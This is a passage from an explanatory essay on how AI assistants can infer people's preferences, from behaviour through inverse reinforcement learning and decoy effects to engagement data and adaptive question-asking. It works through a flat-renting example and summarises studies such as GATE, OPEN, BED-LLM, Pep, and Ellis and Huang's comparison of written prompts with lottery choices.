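*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

where *r* is the immediate reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. With *Q* in place of *U*, the noisy choice model gives the probability of each action. For the saver, *r* is low because the journey is long, but *Q* can still be high because the next state includes a deposit. Rawat and Rust show that economists and machine learning researchers developed closely related versions of this model independently.

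One common method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features. A program starts with trial weights and predicts the behaviour of someone who is more likely, but not certain, to choose options with higher rewards. It then compares the average amount of each feature in the predicted and real behaviour. If real drivers cover an average of 12 kilometres of motorway and the simulated drivers cover 20, the program lowers the weight on motorways and tries again until the averages match.

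A program could instead copy what people do in each situation without inferring what they want, but copying is little use when the situation changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that past data can't show directly what a lower tax would do. Economists used buyers' choices under the existing tax to estimate their preferences, then used those preferences to predict what buyers would choose under other rates.

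The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality. They were comparing methods of computing routes, so the result doesn't show whether the app picks better routes than drivers would alone.

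Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward. Suppose we add a bonus to the tenant's reward for moving into a certain flat, then subtract it in the next period, scaled up to offset discounting. The tenant's choices stay the same because the two changes cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a proof by Magnac and Thesmar that this is essentially the only ambiguity, provided the observer knows the discount factor γ and where each action leads. Researchers remove it by assuming the value of part of the reward in advance. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions while actions keep leading to the same places, but it can make them wrong when that changes, for example after a new railway line opens.

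Observers rarely know a person's whole situation. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the model leaves out something relevant, the learned reward can reflect the person's beliefs and constraints, such as a budget that rules out anywhere closer, as well as their preferences.

### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Suppose a tenant's *w* is 0.5, but an old timetable has convinced them that flat B saves 40 minutes instead of ten. They think they are gaining 4 × 0.5 = 2 units of utility for one unit of rent, so they choose B 73% of the time. A tenant with *w* = 2 and the correct timetable would choose B just as often. An assistant that assumes tenants have the correct timetable will therefore become more confident in the wrong answer as it sees more choices. If the tenant chooses B seven times out of ten, it will give *w* = 2 a probability of 0.89, and after a hundred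 choices in about the same proportion, it will be almost certain that *w* = 2.

The assistant could ask the tenant how long they think the journey takes. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of watching can solve the general problem. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a "planner", which is how the person turns wants into actions, with all their biases. An observer sees only the actions. If a tenant always takes the closer flat, at least three explanations fit:

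- The tenant wants a short journey and chooses well.
- The tenant wants a long journey and always picks the flat they like least.
- The tenant has no preference about journeys and takes the closer flat regardless.

All three predict every choice the tenant will ever make, so further choices can't rule any of them out. In the noisy choice formula, reversing the signs of both utilities and of β gives the perverse tenant and leaves the probability the same. The formula excludes such a person only because we assume that β is positive, and that assumption about people doesn't come from the data.

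When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Turning the sensible tenant into the perverse one takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. A realistic account of a person is much longer, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The theory that people want exactly what they do is shorter because it needs none of this detail, so an assistant that preferred the simplest explanation would conclude that nobody ever makes a mistake.

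Armstrong and Mindermann prove the part of their argument about minus signs, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a realistic account must be longer, and support this with informal arguments, such as the fact that no one has yet found a short one.

Nobody takes the perverse tenant seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is because people share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Without shared assumptions, people wouldn't agree so often about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann propose building some of these "normative assumptions" into the software. Some researchers have done this for particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimated the bias and the preferences together. Others start from the noisy choice model and let the planner adapt to the person. But someone has to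 choose the assumptions, and the economists who argue about Joe and his cake disagree about which ones to use.

### Decoys

The list of options can also push choices in a predictable direction. De Peuter and colleagues imagine that 70% of people pick a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London when both come with free coffee. Adding a London trip without coffee should make no difference, because it is plainly worse than the London trip with coffee. If 40% of people now pick London with coffee, the added trip has worked as a decoy.

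The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce the decoy effect. With several options, it gives each a probability proportional to exp(*U*/β), so adding an option never makes any of the others more likely to be chosen. *DeepHalo* (2026), a neural network model of choice, allows for decoys by letting each option's utility depend on which others are present.

An assistant that ignores decoys will misjudge the weight *w*. In the original example, the utilities of the £1,200 and £1,500 flats differ by 3 − 3*w*. If flat D, which the £1,500 flat dominates, adds 0.6 to the apparent utility of the £1,500 flat, the assistant will overestimate *w* by 0.2, or £2 a minute. An assistant that learns from feedback on its own proposals chooses which options the person sees, so it may cause the shift that it then mistakes for a preference.

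De Peuter and colleagues replace the choice formula with a model from cognitive science. In this model, people have stable preferences but only a rough sense of what each option is worth to them, and they compare options feature by feature with some error. If one option beats another on every feature, that is evidence that it is good, so a sensible but uncertain person will lean towards the option that beats the decoy.

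In one test, the model inferred a utility function from people's judgements of which of two voting districts was more compact. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, its agreement with rankings that small groups had made separately was 0.62, against 0.16 for the Bradley–Terry model. This is better evidence than a match rate, because ranking districts was a different task from the choices that trained the model. Compactness isn't a matter of taste, though. A question with two options also can't include a decoy, so the gain presumably comes from how the model handles comparisons between features.

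Another test was closer to the tenant's problem. Participants had each ranked hundreds of sets of three rental properties by value for money. Using the recorded answers of 75 of them, the new model predicted a person's remaining choices better than the Bradley–Terry model at every stage from the first question to the twenty-fifth. On choices among six cars with 21 features each, it again predicted better than Bradley–Terry but worse than a simpler method, in which the weights shift with the average features of the cars on the list.

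*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach and changes the question to suit the formula. It reports that when the question focused people on how much each course of action improved their prospects, a system that assumed they were judging by this standard learned near-optimal behaviour more often. Wording the question around regret brought no consistent improvement.

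### When clicks reflect impulse

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders bigger ones. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

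An inversion problem arises when designers want to know a mental state, such as a preference, but have data only on behaviour. More data will improve the pantry's predictions of what its owner eats without showing what the owner would rather eat. Kleinberg et al. compare the task to sonar, which requires physics to convert an echo's travel time into a distance. Inferring preferences from clicks likewise requires a theory of what leads people to click.

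Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. It ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by friends of another religion lower in India, even after the researchers allowed for how interesting the user found the content. But when the researchers asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts by both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people consider more deliberately, showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. These results suggest that the feed had learned from quick, automatic reactions.

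In 2023, Kleinberg et al. knew of no formal technique for solving such problems, but suggested several partial remedies. A platform can compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people click on a kind of post but seldom read to the end or comment, the click is weak evidence that they want more of it. A platform can also survey a small sample of users about what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that relationship to infer what everyone else wants. Imperfect corrections help too, such as those search engines already make for people's habit of clicking whatever is near the top of the page.

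According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the company asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had marked as true interests. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta added the model's predictions to its ranking, alongside engagement. In a trial with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

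Meta reported these figures itself, and it judged the results by ratings that users gave moments after watching. Someone who enjoyed an hour of videos may truthfully say that the videos matched their interests and still wish they had gone to bed. Engagement and ratings also rose together, so the trial can't show what Meta would do if they conflicted.

Engagement and stated wishes don't always conflict. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected, for each of 806 users, the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet whether the user wanted to see more like it. Overall, users liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly better, by 0.06 of a standard deviation, but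 they liked the political tweets the algorithm selected less, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and those tweets were also much angrier.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the ten tweets that each user said they wanted most. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Users' considered preferences therefore still favoured their own camp, whereas in the Facebook audit asking people had reduced the bias towards their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that this favouritism may be partly deliberate. The simulation shows how the content would change, but not whether users would be better off, because a feed ranked by people's answers will always match those answers.

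In two studies from 2026, people judged whole feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds had more reliable news sources. But the researchers had selected people whose clicks already differed from their stated wishes, and the participants were judging their own work. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one based on an interview about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29%, and had no preference 23% of the time. When participants specified their wishes through a structured manual method instead, 33% preferred the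 resulting feed and 28% the baseline, which is not a reliable difference.

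## How does an assistant decide what to ask?

An assistant that only watches a tenant has to learn from whatever choices the tenant happens to make, and many of those reveal little about the weight *w*. An assistant that can ask questions can pick the ones likely to tell it most. Adaptive elicitation, which chooses each question in the light of the answers so far, usually works as a loop:

1. Hold a belief about the person's utility function, such as a probability for each possible *w*.
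2. Draw up some questions to choose from.
3. Score each question by how useful its answer is likely to be.
4. Ask the best one and update the belief with Bayes's rule.
5. Either stop and recommend something, or go round again.

Methods differ mainly in what they count as a useful answer.

### Expected information gain

Suppose again that the tenant's *w* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 (£5 or £20 for each minute saved) and that β is 1. The assistant could ask whether they would pay £100 a month more to live ten minutes closer to work. A tenant with *w* = 0.5 says yes 38% of the time, and a tenant with *w* = 2 says yes 73% of the time. If the assistant asks about £500 instead, those figures fall to 1% and 5%, so the answer will almost always be no from either tenant.

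A question's expected information gain is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the assistant's uncertainty. For two possibilities with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 1 bit when the two values of *w* are equally likely and 0 when one is certain, so the assistant starts with 1 bit. If the tenant accepts the £100 offer, the probability that *w* is 2 rises to 0.66 and the uncertainty falls to 0.93 bits. If the tenant refuses, the probability falls to 0.30 and the uncertainty to 0.88 bits. The assistant puts the chance of acceptance at 55%, so the average uncertainty left is 0.91 bits and the gain is about 0.09 bits. The same calculation for the £500 offer gives a gain of about 0.01 bits.

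Asking about £250 for 20 minutes would gain 0.31 bits, more than either. Both kinds of tenant would lose more by choosing wrongly, so the noisy choice model predicts fewer mistakes (18% say yes if *w* is 0.5, and 82% if it is 2). An assistant shouldn't scale up its questions too far, though, because saving 20 minutes may not be worth exactly twice as much as saving ten. Agranov and Ortoleva's students also wavered between options with competing attractions, even when the average payouts were well apart.

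An answer can be hard to predict and still be useless. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that wants to recommend films and asks about ice cream. The assistant can't predict the answer, but the answer won't narrow down the person's taste in films. Information gain can also be written as the uncertainty about the answer now, minus the average uncertainty that would remain about the answer if the assistant already knew the person's preferences. For the £100 question this is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, as before. For the ice cream question the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero. Some earlier methods for language models left out the second term, so they could choose questions like the ice cream one.

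### Value of information

Information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about *w*, even if that would not change the final choice, whereas the value of information measures only the expected improvement in that choice.

In the earlier example, the tenant chooses between a cheap flat and one that costs £140 a month more but is ten minutes closer. The more expensive flat is worth the money only if *w* is above 1.4. Without asking anything, the assistant would recommend the cheap flat, and it would still do so if the tenant refused the £100 offer. If the tenant accepts, the assistant switches to the more expensive flat, which is now better by about £9 a month on average. Since the tenant accepts 55% of the time, the question is worth about £5 a month.

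If the more expensive flat costs £210 more, neither possible weight would justify choosing it, so learning more about *w* would not help the tenant.

| Question | Information gain | Value if the dearer flat costs £140 more | Value if it costs £210 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 for 10 minutes | 0.01 bits | £1 a month | £0 |
| £100 for 10 minutes | 0.09 bits | £5 a month | £0 |
| £250 for 20 minutes | 0.31 bits | £16 a month | £0 |

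*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* concludes that an assistant can safely ignore information that isn't worth the effort of obtaining. That calculation goes wrong if the assistant looks only one question ahead. Suppose the more expensive flat costs £160 more. One acceptance of the £100 offer raises the average estimate to 1.49, which isn't enough to change the advice, so a single question has no value. Two acceptances raise it to 1.68, which is enough, and a pair of such questions is worth about £3 a month. An assistant that judged each question only by its immediate value would never ask the first one. It could plan several questions ahead, which takes much more computation, or score questions by information gain, which would give the first question a positive score.

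*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) addresses the problem that a person's full utility function is often impossible to obtain because there are too many outcomes to ask about. Its assistant holds a probability distribution over utility functions and refines it with each answer. It stops asking and makes a recommendation once the recommendation's expected loss of utility falls below a preset threshold.

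With the £140 flat, the expected loss before any questions is £30 a month, because there is a 50% chance that *w* is 2, which would make the cheap flat £60 a month worse. If the tenant keeps accepting offers of £100 for ten minutes, the expected loss after each answer is £31, £19, £11 and then £6. The first acceptance changes the recommendation. The chance of a mistake falls from 50% to 34%, but a mistake would now cost £90 a month instead of £60. With a threshold of £10, the assistant stops after four questions. If it asks about £250 for 20 minutes instead, two acceptances bring the loss down to £4, so it can stop after two questions.

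### Minimax regret

An assistant may have no sensible probabilities for *w*, only a range, such as 0.5 to 2. It can still calculate the most the tenant could lose by choosing each flat instead of the other. The cheap flat could leave the tenant £60 a month worse off (if *w* is 2), and the £140 flat could leave them £90 a month worse off (if *w* is 0.5). The minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum loss, which here is the cheap flat.

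The assistant can use the same rule to choose questions. Suppose it asks whether the tenant would pay £125 for ten minutes. If the tenant says no, *w* is below 1.25 and the cheaper flat is certainly the right choice. If the tenant says yes, *w* is at least 1.25 and the more expensive flat can be at most £15 worse. Either answer cuts the largest possible loss from £60 to £15 or less.

Wang and Boutilier compared several procedures for reducing the worst-case loss with as few questions as possible, using gambles like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, by Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, deals with products that come in many configurations, where fixed constraints determine which combinations a seller can supply.

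Guarding against an unlikely worst case can mean choosing the option with the lower expected value. An assistant that was 95% sure that *w* is 2 would expect the more expensive flat to be better by about £52 a month, but minimax regret would still pick the cheaper one. My calculation for the £125 question also assumed that the tenant's answer would match their true weight. Under the noisy choice model, a tenant with *w* = 2 would refuse that offer 32% of the time, and the assistant would then permanently rule out their true weight.

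### Asking in words

All these calculations work only if someone has already decided which features matter. A tenant who can't stand damp will never get to mention it to an assistant that asks only about rent and commuting. A language model can ask about almost anything, and the person can answer in their own words.

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested a method called generative active task elicitation (GATE). This early test used the 2023 version of GPT-4. They told the model to ask whatever question would reveal most beyond what it had already covered, but it did not explicitly calculate information gain. One version invented examples for the person to judge, such as an article on fusion cooking. Another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third asked open-ended ones, such as what hobbies the person had and why they enjoyed them.

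The 388 participants each spent up to five minutes on one method in one of three areas: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some answered one of the three kinds of question, and others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the articles task, some instead labelled real news articles that the software had picked at random or for variety. Everyone then judged a set of new cases (16 articles, 28 bread thefts or 54 addresses), and GPT-4 used their earlier responses to estimate how likely they were to say yes to each.

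The score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, with extra credit for reaching a high probability early. This is similar to the match rate. We can use it to compare ways of asking, but not to tell whether GPT-4 would have chosen better articles than the participants did.

Open-ended questions beat the written paragraphs by a statistically significant margin on articles and email addresses, and they also beat both kinds of labelling on articles. They did about as well as the paragraphs on the task about stealing bread. In the first version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) found GATE ahead of written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons when speed counted and in 6 of 10 when only the final score did. Yes-or-no questions were ahead in every area, though the groups on the bread task were too small to rule out chance. Many of the differences were no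 longer statistically significant by the end of five minutes, so GATE's advantage was partly that it learned sooner, and further questions added little after a few minutes.

The written paragraphs also showed that people can be bad at describing their own standards. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of the important points at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterward.

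When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model, open-ended questions kept their lead on articles but fell behind on email addresses. One participant had said that an address need not have a full stop after the @ sign, and GPT-4o predicted from this that they would reject "user@domain.edu". The participant was consistent, since an address that need not contain a full stop may still contain one, but Li and colleagues attributed the mismatch to a noisy answer.

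### Where prompted models ask poorly

A model that is only told to ask good questions can get stuck on one topic. Li and colleagues also tried Mixtral, an open-weight model. One user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten questions later. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience, "either in a post-apocalyptic scenario or in real-world emergency preparedness".

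Asking about a user's preferences can make an assistant's answer worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites PrefDisco, an evaluation of frontier models in which 29% of attempts to elicit a preference produced an answer that suited the user less well than a generic one.

One problem is that models lose track of what they have learned. In a guessing game that Choudhury and colleagues ran, GPT-4o-mini learned that the mystery person was a male civil rights figure, but its list of candidates still included Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. An assistant that keeps impossible candidates on its list will waste questions ruling them out again.

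### Putting the calculation back

Several groups have let a language model suggest questions and used a separate calculation to choose among them. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) set up 150 shopping tasks, each with ten products of one kind, such as phone cases. One copy of GPT-4 played a shopper who wanted one of the ten. Each turn, another copy proposed eight yes-or-no questions and judged how well each product would fit each answer, and the program picked the question that left the least uncertainty on average. The assistant found the right product more often with three questions chosen this way than GPT-4 alone did with four. Three yes-or-no answers can separate at most eight products, so there isn't much room to do better.

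Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested a method called OPEN on real people in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. OPEN again uses a utility function with weights. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that might matter, such as whether an article is about science, and ranks them by importance. The program starts with a wide range of possible weights for each feature, widest for those GPT-4 ranked highest. It then calculates the expected information gain of all 990 comparisons between two options with two features each, and selects the comparison with the highest. GPT-4 turns that comparison into an ordinary question with sample articles, and the program updates the weights after the person picks one.

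Between 39 and 48 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. Handa and colleagues scored each system on how accurately it predicted those choices, again with credit for speed. OPEN did better than GPT-4 working alone, which they traced to two causes. When the questions were the same, OPEN's weights predicted choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. OPEN's comparisons were also more informative than ones GPT-4 made up, when the method of prediction was the same.

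When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind. OPEN's overall lead therefore came largely from keeping an explicit record of the weights, and no system in the study combined such a record with open-ended answers. Wording also mattered, as people who had to interpret bare lists of features revealed their preferences much less accurately. Users of GPT-4's open-ended version complained of repeated questions, and one wrote that the chatbot behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

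BED-LLM, a method from Choudhury and colleagues, drops the fixed list of features. The language model writes varied guesses about what the person wants and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then proposes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how a person matching each guess would answer. The program uses those estimates to compute each question's information gain and asks the question with the highest.

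Most of the evidence comes from the game of 20 Questions, with another language model giving the answers. Across six language models and three categories (animals, celebrities and things), BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simple prompting. With GPT-4o and celebrities, the success rates were:

| How GPT-4o chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 45% |
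| Prompting with written reasoning before each question | 63% |
| Picking from BED-LLM's own candidate questions by judgement | 50% |
| BED-LLM without discarding guesses that conflict with the answers | 52% |
| BED-LLM | 86% |

GPT-4o picked badly from a set of good questions when it relied on its own judgement, so having good questions available was clearly not enough. All six models date from 2024, so the table is poor evidence about how current models ask questions when simply prompted.

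A second test involved taste in films, which is vaguer than a fact like a celebrity's name. Language models played 200 users with written film profiles. After asking up to five questions, the system recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated them from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from simple prompting, though prompting did better by comparison than it had in 20 Questions. Scoring questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, which is the ice cream mistake, did no better than prompting.

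### Learning from other people's answers

An assistant can ask fewer questions if it knows which preferences tend to go together. Bose and colleagues imagine two people who ask an AI about a headache. One is pregnant and should avoid ibuprofen, and the other is a runner who wants quick relief before tomorrow's race. A question like this can involve 20 to 30 preferences, from safety to tone, but each person cares about two to four of them.

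The Pep method first learns from complete preference profiles of other users. For example, it might learn that people who worry about the safety of a medicine usually want reassurance more than clinical detail. When a new user answers a question about safety, Pep also updates its estimate of the tone they would like, without asking about it. Pep asks five questions, predicts the rest of the user's profile, and passes the profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the reply. Pep's statistical model has about 10,000 parameters.

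Bose and colleagues compared it with an 8-billion-parameter language model that they had trained to ask questions by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only for how well the final reply suited the user, so training provided little information about which questions had helped. On mathematics problems, the model ended up asking every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

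The users were simulated, with profiles written in advance, and GPT-4.1 graded how well each reply fitted the profile. On a scale where 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written with the full profile, Pep averaged 80.8 and the reinforcement learning system 68.5. Bose and colleagues summarise Pep as needing 3–5 times fewer interactions, but the figure varied widely by subject. It was 2.5 times fewer on mathematics and 7 times fewer on medicine. On the other two subjects, the reinforcement learning system had still not matched, after fifteen questions, what Pep achieved after one.

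A system that asks nothing and gives everyone a reply suited to the average user scores 75.5 on average, so Pep's five questions added only about five points to reach 80.8. The reinforcement learning system did worse than asking nothing.

Choosing the questions well accounted for only a small part of Pep's gain. After five questions, Pep had closed 24% of the gap between the average-user reply and the ideal one. With five random questions it closed 21%, and with six it matched the 24%. When Bose and colleagues removed Pep's knowledge of which preferences go together, its score stayed close to the average-user level however many questions it asked. On social problems, another system, CollabLLM, changed its follow-up question in response to the user's answer 75% of the time, more often than Pep, but scored only 25. Its follow-ups were about general topics such as the user's background.

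### Counting questions, minutes and effort

| Method | Who answered the questions | How the study measured the cost |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people | Minutes, and ratings of mental demand |
| OPEN | About 40 people per version | Minutes, and ratings of mental demand |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues' method | Simulated shoppers | Number of questions |
| BED-LLM | Language models | Number of questions |
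| Pep | Simulated users | Number of questions |

In the table, the largest reductions in the number of questions come from studies with simulated users, who never get tired or bored. A count of questions also misses the extra effort of writing a paragraph about one's hobbies rather than a one-word answer. When Li and colleagues used language models to simulate their participants, the simulated people ranked the methods much as real people did for articles and email addresses, but not for the morality of stealing bread. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing ways of asking about films, but less reliable where people's reasons are harder to put into a short profile.

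The studies with real people found that good questions need not be tiring to answer. GATE's participants generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. OPEN's comparisons were about as demanding as GPT-4's open-ended questions. Neither study measured what the extra accuracy was worth to anyone, so neither shows when the assistant should have stopped asking.

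For the tenant, we can at least estimate the value of an answer. An answer worth £5 a month is worth £60 over a year's lease, which easily justifies the minute it takes to give. Choosing a better article to read over breakfast is worth far less, so an assistant that recommends news should ask a question only if the answer will improve many later recommendations.

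## Do people convey more by describing what they want or by choosing?

Instead of answering an assistant's questions, a tenant could write a short description ("somewhere quiet, not too far from work, under £1,400") or choose between a few pairs of listings. The description can cover anything the tenant thinks of, but it doesn't show how much more rent they would pay to live closer to work. The tenant's choices give evidence about that trade-off, but not about features the listings share.

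Ellis and Huang directly compared describing and choosing in their lottery experiment. Each of the 267 subjects made 13 choices, wrote a prompt for an AI agent while able to look back at those choices, and then made 13 new choices that served as the benchmark. One agent received only the subject's first 13 choices, and another received only the prompt. Both ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Subjects had a reason to write carefully because an agent's picks could determine their bonus.

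| What the prediction used | Match rate on the new choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's first 13 choices | 73% |
| The first 13 choices | 74% |
| An expected-utility model fitted to the first 13 choices | 75% |

Choices led prompts by three points, a gap that is too consistent to be chance but comes to less than half a question per person. The lead was four points on the easy questions and two on the hard ones, though the two-point lead could be chance.

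The expected-utility model did about as well as Claude, since a difference of one point could easily be chance. It describes each person with two numbers, ρ and β. The utility of *x* dollars is *x*^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payout and higher for someone more cautious. β is the amount of noise in the noisy choice model. For 70% of people ρ was between 0 and 1, and the medians in that group were about 0.34 for ρ and 0.17 for β. Someone with those values would take $2 for sure over an even chance of $4 or nothing about 19 times out of 20. A formula this simple works because only amounts and chances matter in a lottery, and it would be harder to write one for flats.

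### What the prompts left out

Ellis and Huang conclude that the prompts did worse because people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. When Claude had only a person's prompt, it matched 70% of that person's earlier choices, even though the person could look at those choices while writing. Ellis and Huang then had Claude write prompts from the same choices, with the same instructions. With Claude's prompts, the agent matched 80% of the earlier choices and 73% of the new ones, about as good as when it was given the choices themselves. A written description can therefore convey most of what choices reveal, if someone works out what the choices have in common.

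People's prompts averaged 239 characters and often used words such as "highest" and "chance". Claude's averaged 1,546 characters and tended to use "expected" and "value". The closer a person's prompt was in meaning to Claude's, the smaller the gap between the two agents. But people's prompts were also much shorter, so part of the problem may have been a lack of patience rather than insight. People also wrote without help, and questions from a language model can draw out more than people write on their own, as GATE's questions did for articles and email addresses.

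Even a perfect description of someone's preferences wouldn't reproduce the mistakes they make when choosing, so the 70% figure doesn't mean that the prompts missed 30% of what people wanted.

For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much room the agents had to improve. The study's main text doesn't report how often these subjects gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva's students offer a rough idea, because Ellis and Huang took four of their first five hard questions from that experiment. The students answered each hard question in three rounds, and 39–51% changed their answer to a given question. Those who changed gave the same answer in only one of the three pairs of rounds, so across all the students, two answers to the same hard question agreed 66–74% of the time. Claude, using people's choices, matched their answers to 69% of the new hard questions.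 If these subjects wavered as much as the students did, Claude predicted their answers about as well as their own earlier answers would have. But they were a different group answering altered questions.

### People whose choices break the rules

Some of the questions tested for Allais-type patterns, in which people depart from expected utility theory in a predictable way. In one, people chose between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of $3 and a 20% chance of $4, which is the same choice with both chances divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who maximises expected utility takes the sure $3 in the first question when *u*(3) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(4). Dividing both sides by four doesn't change which is larger, so they should also take the 25% chance of $3 in the second. But people often take the sure $3 and then the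 20% chance of $4.

A person like this is hard to describe in a prompt. "I like to play it safe" fits the first choice but not the second, and they would have to notice the inconsistency to write a better description. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible patterns each person showed, including patterns in the opposite direction. For the quarter of people who showed none, the estimated match rates were almost equal, at 78% from choices and 77% from prompts. For people with all four, the rates were lower, at 67% from choices and 61% from prompts.

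The evidence that the gap widens for such people is weak with Claude but stronger with GPT-5.4, which Ellis and Huang used to repeat the analysis. GPT-5.4 matched 72% of people's new choices when it worked from their prompts and 74% when it worked from their earlier choices. For people with all four patterns, it matched about ten percentage points more when it used earlier choices. For people with none, it matched two points more when it used prompts, a difference that could be chance.

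It isn't clear that an agent serves these people better by copying their choices. An agent that had learned Savage's original pattern of choices would have scored a higher match rate by repeating what he later saw as an error. People whose choices convey the most, as measured by match rate, may therefore also be the ones who most need their choices corrected.

The test also favours choices because it scored the agent on predicting more choices of the same kind. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues argue in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get* that each extra question provides information but also leads people to adapt their way of deciding to the task. A subject who develops a habit for comparing lotteries on a screen will carry it into the next 13 pairs, and an agent that has seen the habit gets credit for predicting it. That habit may be a poor guide to how the same person would choose a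 pension.

### Combining words and choices

An assistant could use both sources, but the agents here did no better with both than with choices alone. When Ellis and Huang gave Claude both the prompt and the choices, it did significantly worse than with the choices alone. The prompt-only and choices-only agents disagreed on 26% of the person-question pairs. In those cases, the agent with both sources followed the prompt 66% of the time, although the choices were the better guide on average. GPT-5.4 followed the choices more often and did as well with both sources as with choices alone. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude favored the prompt because Anthropic's training emphasizes users' stated goals, but they didn't test this.

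An assistant could act when the prompt and the choices point to the same lottery, and ask the person when they don't. When the two agreed and the agent given both picked that lottery, it matched the person's choice 81% of the time. When they disagreed, the choices can have been right only slightly more than half the time, because the overall gap in accuracy was small.

Marketers had more success combining methods. In 1993, Huber and colleagues used a large national study to compare ways of predicting what people would choose. The methods drew on three tasks: answering direct questions about features, comparing pairs, and reacting to whole products. Methods that combined tasks consistently predicted better than those that used only one, and the most accurate used all three. Huber and colleagues took this to mean that each task captures a different part of how people choose. One likely reason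 the lottery agents' results were different is that a marketing model combines its sources by a set calculation, whereas a language model selects which source to rely on case by case.

Task order also mattered. Reactions to whole products predicted significantly better when people gave them after the other tasks, which seem to have served as a warm-up. In the lottery experiment, everyone chose first and wrote second. Practice from choosing may have improved the prompts, but people had no earlier task to help them think about what they wanted before they chose.

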